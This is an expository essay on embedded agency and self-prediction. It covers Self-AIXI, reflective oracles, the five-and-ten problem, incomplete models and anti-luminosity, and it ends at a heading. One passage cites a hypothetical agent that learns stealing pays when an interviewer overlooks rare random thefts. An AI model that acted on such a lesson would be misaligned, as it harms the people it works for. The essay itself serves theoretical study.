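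This argument applies only to forecasts that are as reliable as the decision itself. Suppose a traveller plans to spend the evening comparing two flights. After a minute, she may be 90 per cent sure that she will choose the morning one. That is enough for her to ask a friend whether he could drive her to the airport at six, but not to buy the ticket, because she might still find a reason to prefer the other flight.

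## What changes when the self-model describes a policy?

A traveller who is 90 per cent sure that she will choose the morning flight has forecast a single decision. She may also know her policy, which is the rule she uses to decide, such as always taking the cheapest flight that arrives before noon. The policy covers every list of flights she might see, but she needs the actual list to work out which flight she will take.

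### A one-line rule with a large memory

Suppose a thermostat in a cellar records the temperature every minute and keeps the readings for a year. At ten bits each, the 525,600 readings fill 5,256,000 bits, so the memory has 2^5,256,000 possible states. The thermostat's policy fits on one line: heat the cellar whenever the average stored reading is below 12 degrees.

By the counting argument, a small part of the thermostat can't have a separate state for each state of the memory. But it can hold the one line that determines what the thermostat does in each of those states.

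Most policies have no such short description. An agent that receives ten yes-or-no signals and then either acts or doesn't has 2^1024 possible policies, because it can respond in two ways to each of the 1,024 combinations of signals. Most of these policies take about 1,024 bits to write down. But an agent that follows one of them already contains those bits in some form and, like a quine, needs no second copy. Size therefore doesn't stop an agent from having an exact model of its own policy. The remaining limit is time, since the agent may have to run the policy to find out what it would do in an imagined situation.

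A policy model also omits the current state. Determining whether the heater is on now requires the sum of the stored readings, which takes 30 bits. Tracking the heater through the coming year also requires knowing which old readings will drop out of the average and when, and that requires the whole record.

The diagonal limit is much harder to escape this way. If the thermostat displays a forecast of whether it will heat, and its rule is to do the opposite, it can store that rule exactly and still make every forecast false, as the lamp machine does. An agent that plans by predicting itself has to allow for this possibility, because a policy can consult the agent's model of that policy.

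### Predicting instead of planning

AIXI, the ideal learner that considers every computable environment, chooses its actions by planning. With two possible actions at each step and a 20-step plan, it must compare about a million action sequences, even if it ignores what it might observe along the way. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces most of this planning with predictions of its own behaviour.

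1. It weights every environment it considers possible by how well that environment predicted its past observations. The weighted average is its model of the world.
2. It weights every policy it might be following by how well that policy predicted its own past actions. The weighted average is its self-model.
3. For each action it could take now, it estimates its future reward on the assumption that it will afterwards behave as the self-model predicts.
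4. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose the self-model starts with two policies, equally weighted. One goes left 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. If the agent goes left three times in a row, the probability of this is 0.729 under the first policy and 0.125 under the second, so the first now has about 85 per cent of the weight. The agent's predicted probability of going left again is then about 84 per cent.

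The agent always estimates that the action it takes is at least as good as the behaviour its self-model predicted. The self-model then learns from that action and starts to predict such improvements, so later estimates assume them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes how this can produce long-range planning. If an agent plans *k* steps ahead, and its self-model predicts that it will keep planning *k* steps ahead, the agent is in effect planning 2*k* steps ahead, and so on.

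Catt and colleagues also compared practical approximations of the two agents in five simple environments. The approximation of Self-AIXI did better in three of them and equally well in the other two.

### Putting the agent's own policy on the list

The self-model can learn to predict the agent only if its list of candidate policies includes the agent's actual policy. This is a realizability assumption, the same condition as a grain of truth in game theory. Catt and colleagues suggest that one could add the missing policy to the list and reduce the weights on the others. But the agent's policy depends on its self-model, so changing the list may also change the policy, and the new policy may be missing from the new list.

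Wyeth and colleagues solve this by reusing their list from the grain-of-truth problem. The list contains every policy that a program can compute with one particular reflective oracle. It includes Self-AIXI's own policy, provided that Self-AIXI lets the oracle break ties at random.

One version of the result applies to environments that need no oracle. No program can list all such environments, so the agent's world model has to cover a narrower class. The other version avoids this problem by letting the environments use the oracle too.

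### A corridor the agent never enters

Having the true policy on the list doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Suppose an agent is in a room where it gets one point for every step it stays. It can also enter a corridor, which earns nothing, and then either open a door for ten points or turn back for none. Either way, it returns to the room. The agent knows all this and discounts rewards by 10 per cent per step of delay.

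Staying in the room for ever is then worth 10 points, while repeatedly entering the corridor and opening the door is worth about 47. A full planner would therefore enter. But suppose Self-AIXI's self-model starts out 99.9 per cent confident that the agent would turn back in the corridor and then stay in the room. Self-AIXI then estimates that entering is worth only about 8.1 points, so it stays.

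If the agent were ever in the corridor, it would open the door, because ten points are better than none. The self-model gives this true policy a weight of one in a thousand, so the self-model has a grain of truth. But under both policies, the agent stays in the room until something puts it in the corridor. Each step it stays confirms both policies equally, so the weights never change.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's under an assumption that excludes such cases. The assumption concerns how far the agent falls short of the best possible value after an action. On average, the shortfall after the action that makes it largest must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the agent's actual action, where γ is the weight of a reward one step away. In the example γ is 0.9, so the largest shortfall could be at most about 11 per cent greater than the actual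 one, and the corridor breaks this limit. They conjecture that the assumption holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic classes of environments. Wyeth and colleagues call it slightly unnatural and note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the condition by having the agent occasionally act at random. Eventually a random move takes it into the corridor, where it opens the door, and its self-model learns to predict that action there. The agent then converges to nearly optimal behaviour, and the remaining error depends on how often it explores. If γ is 0.9 and the agent explores one step in a thousand, exploration adds at most 0.02 to the error, on a scale from 0 to 1.

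This can take a very long time. With two actions to choose from, the agent makes any particular random move about once in 2,000 steps. If the corridor were five steps long and the self-model predicted turning back at every step, the agent might need five such moves in a row, which has a probability of about one in 3 × 10¹⁶.

Kim and Lee mainly study an agent that has no model of its environment. It predicts only how much reward will follow each action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. But its future reward depends on its future actions, so its predictions need a grain of truth about its own policy too. The self-reference therefore remains even without a model of the environment, and Kim and Lee again use reflective oracles.

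### One model for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI learns about its policy only from its actions and about its environment only from its observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces the separate mixtures over policies and environments with a single mixture over "universes", each of which predicts the agent's actions and observations together. The agent's own action can therefore be evidence about the rest of the world, including other agents.

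A joint distribution over an agent's own policy and other agents' policies is useful if the other agents resemble it. Suppose an agent and its opponent each follow one of two policies, bold or cautious. The agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to both being bold, 0.4 to both being cautious and 0.1 to each of the two mixed cases. Each player is therefore bold with probability 0.5. If the agent used a separate distribution for each player's policy, it would have to treat the policies as independent and assign 0.25 to each case.

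In this framework, an agent's total prediction error in bits is, on average, at most −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true universe. This bound is 2 bits for the separate mixtures, whether or not the two agents match. For the joint mixture, it is 1.3 bits if they match and 3.3 bits if they don't. The actual errors may be well below these bounds. The paper argues that a simplicity-based prior favours matching agents anyway, since one program used twice is shorter to describe than two different programs.

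The predictions converge to the truth if the mixture includes the true universe. This requirement is stranger than it would be for an ordinary environment, because the true universe contains the agent, and the agent's behaviour depends on its prior. Adjusting the prior to fit the true universe may therefore change the agent's behaviour, and so change the universe that the prior was meant to fit.

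To meet the requirement, the paper constructs a reflective universal inductor, a predictor that averages over programs, giving more weight to simpler ones. These programs may contain agents that use the same predictor. This definition could easily have been contradictory, but the existence theorem shows that at least one predictor satisfies it, so the agent can consider universes that contain itself and others like it. As with reflective oracles, the theorem doesn't provide a way to run the predictor on a real computer.

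### Playing against a copy

The difference between joint and separate mixtures is clearest in the twin prisoner's dilemma, a single round played against an exact copy of oneself. In the paper's version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

An agent with separate mixtures assigns a fixed probability *q* to its opponent cooperating. It expects 2*q* points from cooperating and 1 + 2*q* from defecting, so it defects whatever *q* is.

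Now suppose an agent with a joint mixture is 80 per cent sure that its opponent is a copy and will make the same choice it does. If the opponent is not a copy, the agent expects it to cooperate half the time. Suppose also that the agent's choice is no evidence about whether the opponent is a copy. The expected score is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 points for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 for defecting. With these payoffs, cooperation is better whenever the opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

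Many philosophers would reject this reasoning. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action would cause. The agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's, and defecting earns one more point whatever the copy does, so the theory recommends defecting. The paper instead uses evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. It does so because this makes new kinds of cooperation possible and because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. Neither reason shows that evidential decision theory is the correct theory of rational choice, so the case for cooperating depends on a dispute that the mathematics of self-prediction doesn't settle.

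If such agents play repeatedly and have a grain of truth, they approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices go together with other agents' choices. These beliefs can be false even in equilibrium. Suppose two agents aren't copies, but each believes that if it defected, the other would too. Both cooperate in every round, and each correctly predicts that the other will. The belief that keeps them cooperating might be false, but they never test it because neither defects.

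### Taking five dollars instead of ten

An agent that conditions on its own actions has trouble evaluating its options if it knows its policy too well. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible.

If the agent is certain that it will take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is zero. The expected value of taking the $5 then depends on a conditional probability of the form 0/0, which is undefined. The joint-prediction framework avoids this by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent's model never rules out any action. The model meets this requirement if it includes one universe in which everything happens at random.

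Certainty can do more damage to an agent that reasons by proof. Suppose the agent knows its own source code and the rules of the game, and spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This design can fail, although it looks sensible because one wouldn't expect such a proof to exist. To see how, let P be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

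1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well. In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this from its source code.
5. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof.
6. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof of this kind and takes the $5.

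The agent's reasoning contains no false step, and P is true, yet the agent passes up the $10 because it has proved that it won't take the money. A longer search doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof. The same kind of argument has a good outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, where it lets two programs cooperate by finding a proof that they will.

Changing the order of the search helps in easy cases. If the agent acts on the shortest proof it can find about the outcomes of the two actions, it takes the $10, because it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if someone rewrites the rules of the game in an equivalent form that is harder to analyse, that proof gets longer while the length of the misleading proof barely changes, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

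Slight uncertainty about its own action doesn't necessarily help an agent either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers turning right, it imagines being broken and expects the bad consequences of that damage. The probability of those consequences conditional on turning right is well defined, but it is a terrible estimate of what would happen if the agent simply chose to turn right.

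### Exploring at random

Random exploration gives the agent real experience of the actions it would otherwise avoid. If it picks a bill at random in 1 per cent of rounds, it soon learns what each bill is worth. It also takes the $5 in one round out of 200, which costs it an average of 2.5 cents per round. That loss is small, but the harm from random actions would be much greater if the agent operated the gates of a dam.

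Exploration works only if the agent can't foresee when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent do something else whenever it is too sure of what it will do. Like the lamp machine, the agent then defies its forecasts, but it does so on purpose and only when they are nearly certain. If it takes the $10 unless it gives that action a probability above 99 per cent, a self-model that learns as a logical inductor does would settle near 99 per cent, and the diagonal limit would prevent the excess certainty that harms the agent's decisions.

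A more serious problem is that an exploring agent learns what happens when it does something unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it does so as a policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may overlook it, and the agent learns that stealing is profitable, but if it then makes stealing its policy, nobody will hire it.

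Exploration can also make a good policy look bad. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she shows only low cards, she loses nothing on them, but Bob can infer that any hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on each high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says ½ and she loses only 25 cents. Suppose she normally shows her low cards and hides one as an experiment. Bob takes it for a high card, and she loses $1. She would conclude from this that she should never hide a low card, although always hiding her cards would halve her average loss.

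To choose well here, Alice has to compare whole policies, including what she would do under each one with a card she doesn't hold. A policy-level self-model lets her make that comparison, but she can't determine its values by trying single actions.

### Can an agent put odds on its own choice?

The five-and-ten problem is closely related to an older dispute in philosophy about whether, in Isaac Levi's phrase, "deliberation crowds out prediction." Wolfgang Spohn, in the 1970s, and later Levi argued that someone who is deliberating can't assign probabilities to the options she is choosing between.

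One of their arguments concerns betting. Philosophers often measure how probable someone thinks an event is by the odds at which she will bet on it. Suppose a diner values soup at $1 more than salad. Someone offers her a ticket for $2 that pays $5 if she orders the salad. She buys it and orders the salad, because the $3 profit is more than the $1 she loses by giving up the soup. If the ticket costs 2 cents and pays 5 cents, she refuses it and orders the soup. The odds are the same in both cases, so her decision to bet depends on how much she can win, and we can't infer from it how likely she thought she was to order the salad.

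Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002) and Alan Hájek (2016) defended the possibility of such probabilities. The betting argument does seem to prove too little. A large bet changes the diner's choice, so it is a bad way to measure her expectations, but she could still have them, just as a cup of water has a temperature even if a hot thermometer is a bad way to measure it.

Spohn and Levi also argued that such probabilities would be useless, because a decision depends on how good each option is and not on how likely one is to take it. Self-AIXI partly supports this. It uses its self-model to predict its later actions, but it compares its present options without using the probability that it will take each one. An agent with a joint mixture, however, does use such probabilities. If cooperation is likelier in universes where its opponent is a copy, then cooperating is evidence that it lives in one of them,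 and the strength of this evidence depends on the probability that each universe gave to the action. (The equilibria in that framework draw partly on Spohn's later work on games in which players' choices depend on one another.) Probabilities for one's own choice are also useful outside the decision, as when the traveller asks a friend about a lift before she has chosen her flight.

Levi's further argument is harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent is certain that it will choose the best option and knows which option that is. It must then be certain that it won't take any of the others, so they are no longer open to it and it has nothing left to decide. The undefined value of the $5 bill is a version of this problem. However, the argument depends on certainty. An agent that assigns a 99 per cent probability to taking the $10 still has two options, and it can compare them if it has a sound way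 of estimating what the unlikely one would lead to.

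## Can a model be useful if it leaves part of the world open?

An agent that has no sound odds for its own choice could leave the choice out of its model and describe only what follows each action. For the lamp machine, the whole model would be that the lamp does the opposite of the card. This is true whichever card the forecaster inserts, and she can learn it by watching the machine, unless her method of learning also requires a theory of how she picks the cards.

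Many standard methods do require one, because each of their hypotheses assigns a probability to everything that the learner will observe.

### When every hypothesis is false

A learning problem is realizable if the law that generates the observations is one of the learner's hypotheses. For a Bayesian, this means that the prior gives that law positive probability, a condition known as a grain of truth.

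If none of a forecaster's hypotheses is true, more data may not improve her forecasts. Suppose she assumes she is watching tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, and uses Laplace's rule. But the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of every run she gives a probability of about ⅔ to the side that has just come up, and then every toss in the next run lands on the other side. Her forecasts for heads swing between about ⅓ and ⅔ forever, even though the pattern is simple.

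An embedded agent usually has no true hypothesis about its whole world. Kosoy (2017) points out in *Forecasting using incomplete models* that a forecaster always needs more computation than any hypothesis it considers. A complete hypothesis about the agent's world also covers the agent, so it would have to reproduce the result of the agent's own, longer computation. The agent can't run such a hypothesis unless there is a shortcut. Demski and Garrabrant note that lacking a true hypothesis removes a number of theoretical guarantees.

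One response is to give up on finding the true hypothesis and try only to do as well as the best one on the list, whatever happens. Kosoy objects that such guarantees usually cover only short-term forecasts, whereas a Bayesian who has found the true law can forecast as far ahead as she likes.

### Models that constrain only some features

As a compromise, Kosoy proposes that a forecaster try to learn the simple features that even a very complex world may have. An incomplete model is a set of probability laws that share such a feature and may differ in every other way. The forecaster assigns no probabilities to the laws within the set.

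Kosoy's main example is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which every second bit copies the one before. The set contains every law under which the copying is certain, however the other bits arise. In another example, a sensor with three possible readings gives a uniformly random one 30 per cent of the time, so each reading has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is pointing at.

To learn such a feature, the forecaster sets her probabilities so that no gambler in a group can profit from them without limit, much as a logical inductor sets its prices. If she gives a reading of 0 a probability of 0.04, a gambler who relies on the sensor model can pay 4 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the reading is 0. Under every law in the set, the ticket is worth at least 10 cents, so he gains at least 6 cents on average. Since his gains can't grow without limit, her forecasts must move towards the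 set.

This method requires the set to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two laws in the set is also in the set. If the set contained a law that gives rain a 20 per cent chance and one that gives it an 80 per cent chance, but nothing in between, no single bet against a forecast of 50 per cent would make money under both laws.

Kosoy's theorem covers any countable list of incomplete models that meet some technical conditions. With probability 1, the forecasts converge to every model on the list that contains the true law. This holds even if an opponent chooses the true law from the laws a model allows and makes it depend on the forecasts. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy does not address how much computation the forecasts require.

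The diagonal limit still applies to the parts of the world that a model constrains. The rule that Dawid's opponent follows can't be on the forecaster's list, because her forecasts would then have to converge to a rule that always contradicts them. When a bit is set to the opposite of its forecast, an incomplete model avoids a false forecast only by leaving that bit open.

### Choosing an action by its worst case

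Sets of probability laws can also guide decisions. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Alexander Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy, presents a theory of learning and decision for agents without a true hypothesis. The theory grew out of Kosoy's posts on incomplete models, and its basic objects, infradistributions, generalise sets of probability laws.

A standard example is a quiz with two independent yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A contestant wins $1.10 if she answers correctly and loses $1 if she doesn't, and she may decline to play. The quizmaster asks only one of the questions. He can predict her answers, and he asks a question she would get wrong if there is one.

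A Bayesian who assumes that his choice of question is independent of her answers expects to gain 5 cents a round. But she wins only if she would have answered both questions correctly, which happens one time in four, so she loses an average of 47.5 cents a round.

An infra-Bayesian contestant can leave open how the quizmaster chooses. She rates each action by its lowest expected payoff under any law in her set. This is −47.5 cents for playing and zero for declining, so she declines. Her caution costs her 5 cents a round if the quizmaster actually picks questions at random, and she will refuse more good bets the more her model leaves open. Diffractor and Vanessa also hope to apply the theory to embedded agency and reflection, but describe those applications as more speculative.

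### A simple rule that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn

A predictor that considers every program might be able to learn the copying rule without any special theory. Ray Solomonoff described such a predictor in 1964. Let M(*x*) be the probability that a universal computer, running on random coin tosses, produces an output that starts with *x*. After seeing *x*, the predictor assigns probability M(*xb*)/M(*x*) to the next bit being *b*. If a computable law generates the observations, these predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

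In some sequences, each even bit copies the odd bit before it, but no computable law generates the odd bits. The guarantee doesn't cover these sequences. Experts tried for six years to find out whether the predictor learns the copying rule anyway. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proved that it can fail to learn the rule.

Their proof first finds a string that M barely expects to continue.

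1. Pick a number *n* and start with an empty string *x*. Run more and more programs for longer and longer, so that the estimates of M rise towards their true values.
2. Whenever the estimate for *x*0 or *x*1 exceeds 2^(−*n*), add the other bit to *x*.
3. Each addition gives up more than 2^(−*n*) of a total probability of at most 1, so the additions must stop. When they do, neither continuation has a probability above 2^(−*n*).
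4. *x* itself is far more probable, because a short program can carry out the steps above and print *x* as it goes. The program needs only the number *n*, so M(*x*) is at least about 1/*n*².

With *n* = 40, and ignoring constant factors, M assigns a probability of about three in a billion to *x* being followed by another bit, whether 0 or 1. Almost all the remaining probability goes to the sequence ending after *x*, because the program in step 4 prints the last bit of *x* and then searches forever without printing another.

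Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together for increasing *n* and write every bit twice. A program that stalled at the end of a string now stalls between the two copies of its last bit. At infinitely many even positions, M therefore assigns substantial probability to the sequence having ended, so its probability for the correct second copy does not converge to 1.

This failure is milder than it first seems. Someone who always guessed the bit to which M assigns the higher probability would eventually stop making mistakes on the copies. The harmful sequence is also uncomputable, because no program can tell when the additions in step 2 have stopped.

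### What normalisation repairs

Solomonoff preferred a normalised predictor, which divides the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum. If M assigns probability 0.3 to the correct bit, 0.0003 to the wrong bit and the remaining 0.6997 to the sequence ending, the normalised probability of the correct bit is 0.999.

Suppose a computable rule predicts the bit at infinitely many positions, abstains at the others and is never wrong. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised predictor's probability for the correct bit then tends to 1 at the positions where the rule predicts, however the other bits arise. The result surprised them because they knew of no other predictive result where normalisation made a difference.

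This matters for classification, where a learner sees a series of images and has to predict the label of each. The labels may follow from the images by a simple rule even if no simple law generates the images.

The theorem doesn't cover rules that involve chance, such as one where each even bit copies the bit before it with probability 0.9. It also doesn't give a rate of convergence. With or without normalisation, the predictor isn't computable, because a program can only approach its probabilities in the limit.

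### An agent that treats its actions as data

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) takes the odd bits to be an agent's own actions. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world and predicts only its percepts (observations and rewards). Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history of actions and percepts, so the same hypotheses must explain both. This is the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world, but it makes the problem unrealizable, because joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an opponent picks the actions.

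Suppose an environment has two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward always equals the action. The history alternates between actions and rewards, so each reward copies the bit before it. On the harmful action sequence, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes confident that the next reward will match the action, and the probability it gives to the entire run of rewards falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI has a hypothesis for this environment. If that hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the probability ordinary AIXI gives to the run of rewards never falls below one in a thousand.

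Normalisation helps here too, because it lets joint AIXI's predictor learn every deterministic environment that a program can generate, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

The negative result doesn't show that joint AIXI would fail, because the agent picks its own actions and may never produce a harmful sequence. If it always took action 1, for example, the history would consist entirely of 1s, a computable sequence that even the unnormalised predictor learns. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

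### A predictor that can reuse its own forecasts

The copying rule is an incomplete hypothesis because it assigns no probabilities to the odd bits. We can complete it without adding a theory of those bits by using the predictor's own forecasts for them. No ordinary program can compute the completed hypothesis, because M's probabilities are only limit-computable. But a program with a reflective oracle can query the predictor that contains it. The reflective Solomonoff predictor averages over such programs, so it includes the completed hypothesis. Chiang and Wyeth's *sleeping experts in the reflective solomonoff prior* describes rules of this kind as experts that are awake at some positions and asleep at others.

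Suppose the completed hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe. Its weight is then at least 2^(−100), so the predictor's total loss can exceed the hypothesis's by at most 100 bits, where giving the actual outcome a probability of ½ adds one bit of loss. The two make the same predictions at odd positions, so the predictor's entire loss at even positions is at most 100 bits. It can therefore give the correct copy a probability of ½ or less at most 100 times, even if an opponent chooses the odd bits.

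Kusum extends the argument to rules that specify only a range of probabilities. For each history, a program computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the next bit is 1. For instance, the range might be 0.6 to 0.8 after a 1, and 0 to 1, which excludes nothing, after a 0. The true law can be any law that stays within these bounds.

The completed hypothesis now takes the predictor's forecast and, if it lies outside the range, moves it to the nearest permitted value. A forecast of 0.5 would become 0.6. When the forecast is outside by a distance *d*, this correction gains at least 2*d*² on average, measured in natural logarithms. The total gain can't exceed *B*, the description length in bits times ln 2, so the forecasts approach the permitted ranges with probability 1. The expected number of misses larger than ε is at most

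*B*/(2ε²).

With 100 bits, *B* is about 69.3, so the expected number of misses larger than 0.1 is at most about 3,466. The 100 bits must include a fixed overhead that depends on the predictor and the program encoding, and Kusum doesn't give a figure for it. The misses can come at any time, so a forecaster can't wait out the first 3,466 bits and rely on the rest. If the range is for an event that takes ten bits to unfold, the same calculation allows about 36,000 misses.

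This theorem covers a narrower class of models than Kosoy's, but it applies to a single general-purpose predictor and gives a quantitative result. It also covers rules that involve chance. If each even bit copies the bit before it with probability 0.9, the probability that the reflective predictor assigns to a copy at even positions converges to 0.9. It is not known whether the same holds for Solomonoff's normalised predictor.

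### Calibration on every sequence

Kusum also proves that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence, with no assumption about how the bits arise. A computable function can give each possible forecast a weight between 0 and 1, for example to pick out forecasts near 30 per cent. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted average difference between outcomes and forecasts tends to zero. If it didn't, a hypothesis that slightly raised or lowered those forecasts would gain on the predictor without limit.

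If a program can compute a function from approximations to a forecast, the function must be continuous, so it gives nearby forecasts similar weights, as in smooth calibration. Dawid's opponent therefore doesn't break the guarantee, and the forecasts approach ½, as in defensive forecasting. The theorem about ranges doesn't help against him, because no ordinary program can compute his rule, which depends on the predictor's own forecasts.

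### Doing without the oracle

In Kusum's theorem about ranges, ordinary programs compute the bounds, and only the predictor needs the reflective oracle. The predictor is at best limit-computable, so an agent may be able to write down a rule in full but can't run the predictor that is guaranteed to learn it.

The predictor needs the oracle because it considers every program at once. A forecaster with a finite list of rules can do without it. Suppose she has 1,000 rules that start with equal weights, each of which predicts at some positions and sleeps at others. If she treats a sleeping rule as agreeing with her forecast, then her forecast *p* is a weighted average of the waking rules' predictions and *p* itself. Although *p* appears on both sides of this equation, the solution is the weighted average of the waking rules' predictions. If every rule is asleep, she can forecast ½. After each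 bit, she multiplies the weight of each waking rule by the probability it gave to that bit and divides by the probability she gave. Sleeping rules keep their weights.

If the copying rule is on her list, her total loss on the copied bits is at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. She gives the correct copy a probability of ½ or less at most nine times, no matter who chooses the other bits. Kosoy notes that research on sleeping experts had already covered examples like this one when the forecaster needs to predict only the next observation.

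An agent can use such a list and treat its own actions as the bits that no rule predicts. It can then learn what follows each action without predicting which one it will take. Leaving its actions open is a bigger drawback when it plans several steps ahead. The agent that could walk down a corridor for ten points gets them only if it then opens the door. If its model left that later action open and it judged its options by the worst case, it would have to allow for turning back, so it would never enter. To see that entering is worthwhile, it has to predict or plan what it will do at the door.

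## Can an agent always know what state it is in?

An agent deciding whether a corridor is worth entering has to predict what it will do at the far end. Finding out its current state looks easier, because that requires no prediction. Many philosophers have thought that when we are in certain states, we can always find out that we are. On this view, someone in pain can always find out that she is in pain by paying attention to it.

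Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that an agent cannot always know what state it is in. He calls a condition luminous if, whenever someone is in it, they are in a position to know that they are. His anti-luminosity argument, which uses feeling cold as its main example, concludes that hardly any condition is luminous.

### From dawn to noon

Nora wakes at six feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so she knows that she feels cold whenever she is in a position to know it. The six hours contain 21.6 million milliseconds, and she notices no change from one millisecond to the next.

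Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out the argument as four claims that can't all be true.

1. Nora feels cold at dawn.
2. She doesn't feel cold at noon.
3. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does.
4. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.

The first and third claims imply that Nora knows at dawn that she feels cold. The fourth implies that she still feels cold a millisecond later, and the third implies that she knows that too. Repeating these two steps 21.6 million times gives the result that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts the second claim. The first two claims are part of the story, so either the third or the fourth is false. Williamson rejects the third, which says that feeling cold is luminous.

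He keeps the fourth because he thinks knowledge needs a margin for error, meaning that a person knows something only if it is also true in every case too similar to tell apart from the actual one.

The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, which assumes that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap and concludes that a single grain is a heap. That premise is plausible only because "heap" is vague. If we define a heap as at least 10,000 grains, the premise is false. Goldstein and Waxman (2020), in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, follow Williamson in arguing that exact definitions, by contrast, make the premises of an anti-luminosity argument more plausible. If "cold" has an exact boundary, it is even clearer that Nora can't detect the millisecond in which she crosses it.

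The argument for this limit needs only a state that changes gradually and an agent with a limited ability to tell neighbouring states apart. The agent doesn't have to defy a forecast, since Nora's feelings needn't react to what she thinks about them. Breuer's theorem allows an observer to know coarse facts about a system that contains it, but this limit applies even to whether Nora feels cold, which fits in one bit. Conditions that always hold or never hold can escape the limit, but Williamson regards luminous conditions as curiosities.

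### The price of each level of knowledge

Suppose Nora's sensations have a reading from 0 (freezing) to 100 (very hot), and she feels cold when the reading is below 50. Her margin for error is 5, so at a reading of 30 she can't rule out any reading from 25 to 35. To know that she feels cold, she must be able to rule out every reading of 50 or above, so the actual reading must be below 45.

She knows that she knows she feels cold only if the reading is below 40. At 42, she knows she feels cold, because the highest reading she can't rule out is 47. But at 47 she wouldn't know it, because she couldn't rule out 52. So at 42 she can't rule out that she doesn't know she feels cold.

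Each further level of knowledge requires a reading 5 points lower. If the reading rises steadily from 20 at dawn to 80 at noon, Nora feels cold until nine o'clock, knows it until half past eight, and knows that she knows it until eight. At dawn she has five levels of this knowledge but not a sixth, which requires a reading below 20. Nobody can have ten levels, because that would require a reading below 0, the bottom of the scale.

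### Settling for a weaker claim

When Nora feels cold, she can't always know that she does, but she can always know something close to it. If the reading is below 50, every reading she can't rule out is below 55, so she knows the reading is below 55. John Hawthorne made this point about conditions he called "cozy".

This is useful in practice. Suppose a diver with the same scale and margin has instructions to surface whenever she feels cold. At readings from 45 to just under 50, she should surface but can't know that she should. She could instead follow the rule "surface unless you know that you don't feel cold". She knows that she doesn't feel cold only at 55 or above, so under this rule she should surface at every reading below 55. Whenever she feels cold, she can now know that the rule applies. But she will also surface unnecessarily at readings from 50 to just under 55.

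In that band she also can't know that the rule applies, because "below 55" is no more luminous than "below 50". The diver avoids the problem only for readings at least 5 points below the new boundary. If she also wants to know, whenever she feels cold, that she knows the rule applies, the boundary has to rise to 60. For ten levels of knowledge it has to rise to 100, and she then has to surface under the rule at practically every reading.

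A coarse description helps much more if the states come in separate groups. Suppose readings between 40 and 60 never occur. Then anyone who feels cold has a reading of 40 or less and can rule out everything above 45, so she knows that she feels cold. She also knows that she knows it, and so on. Digital circuits use such gaps, with one range of voltages for 0, another for 1 and an unused range between them. A circuit that has settled can therefore have a luminous state, but its voltage passes through the gap while it switches from 0 to 1.

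For a condition that changes gradually, the limit survives if the agent must always know exactly which side of a boundary it is on. If the agent accepts a weaker claim, the limit weakens to a loss of one margin per level. If no states lie near the boundary, the limit disappears.

### Why should knowledge need a margin?

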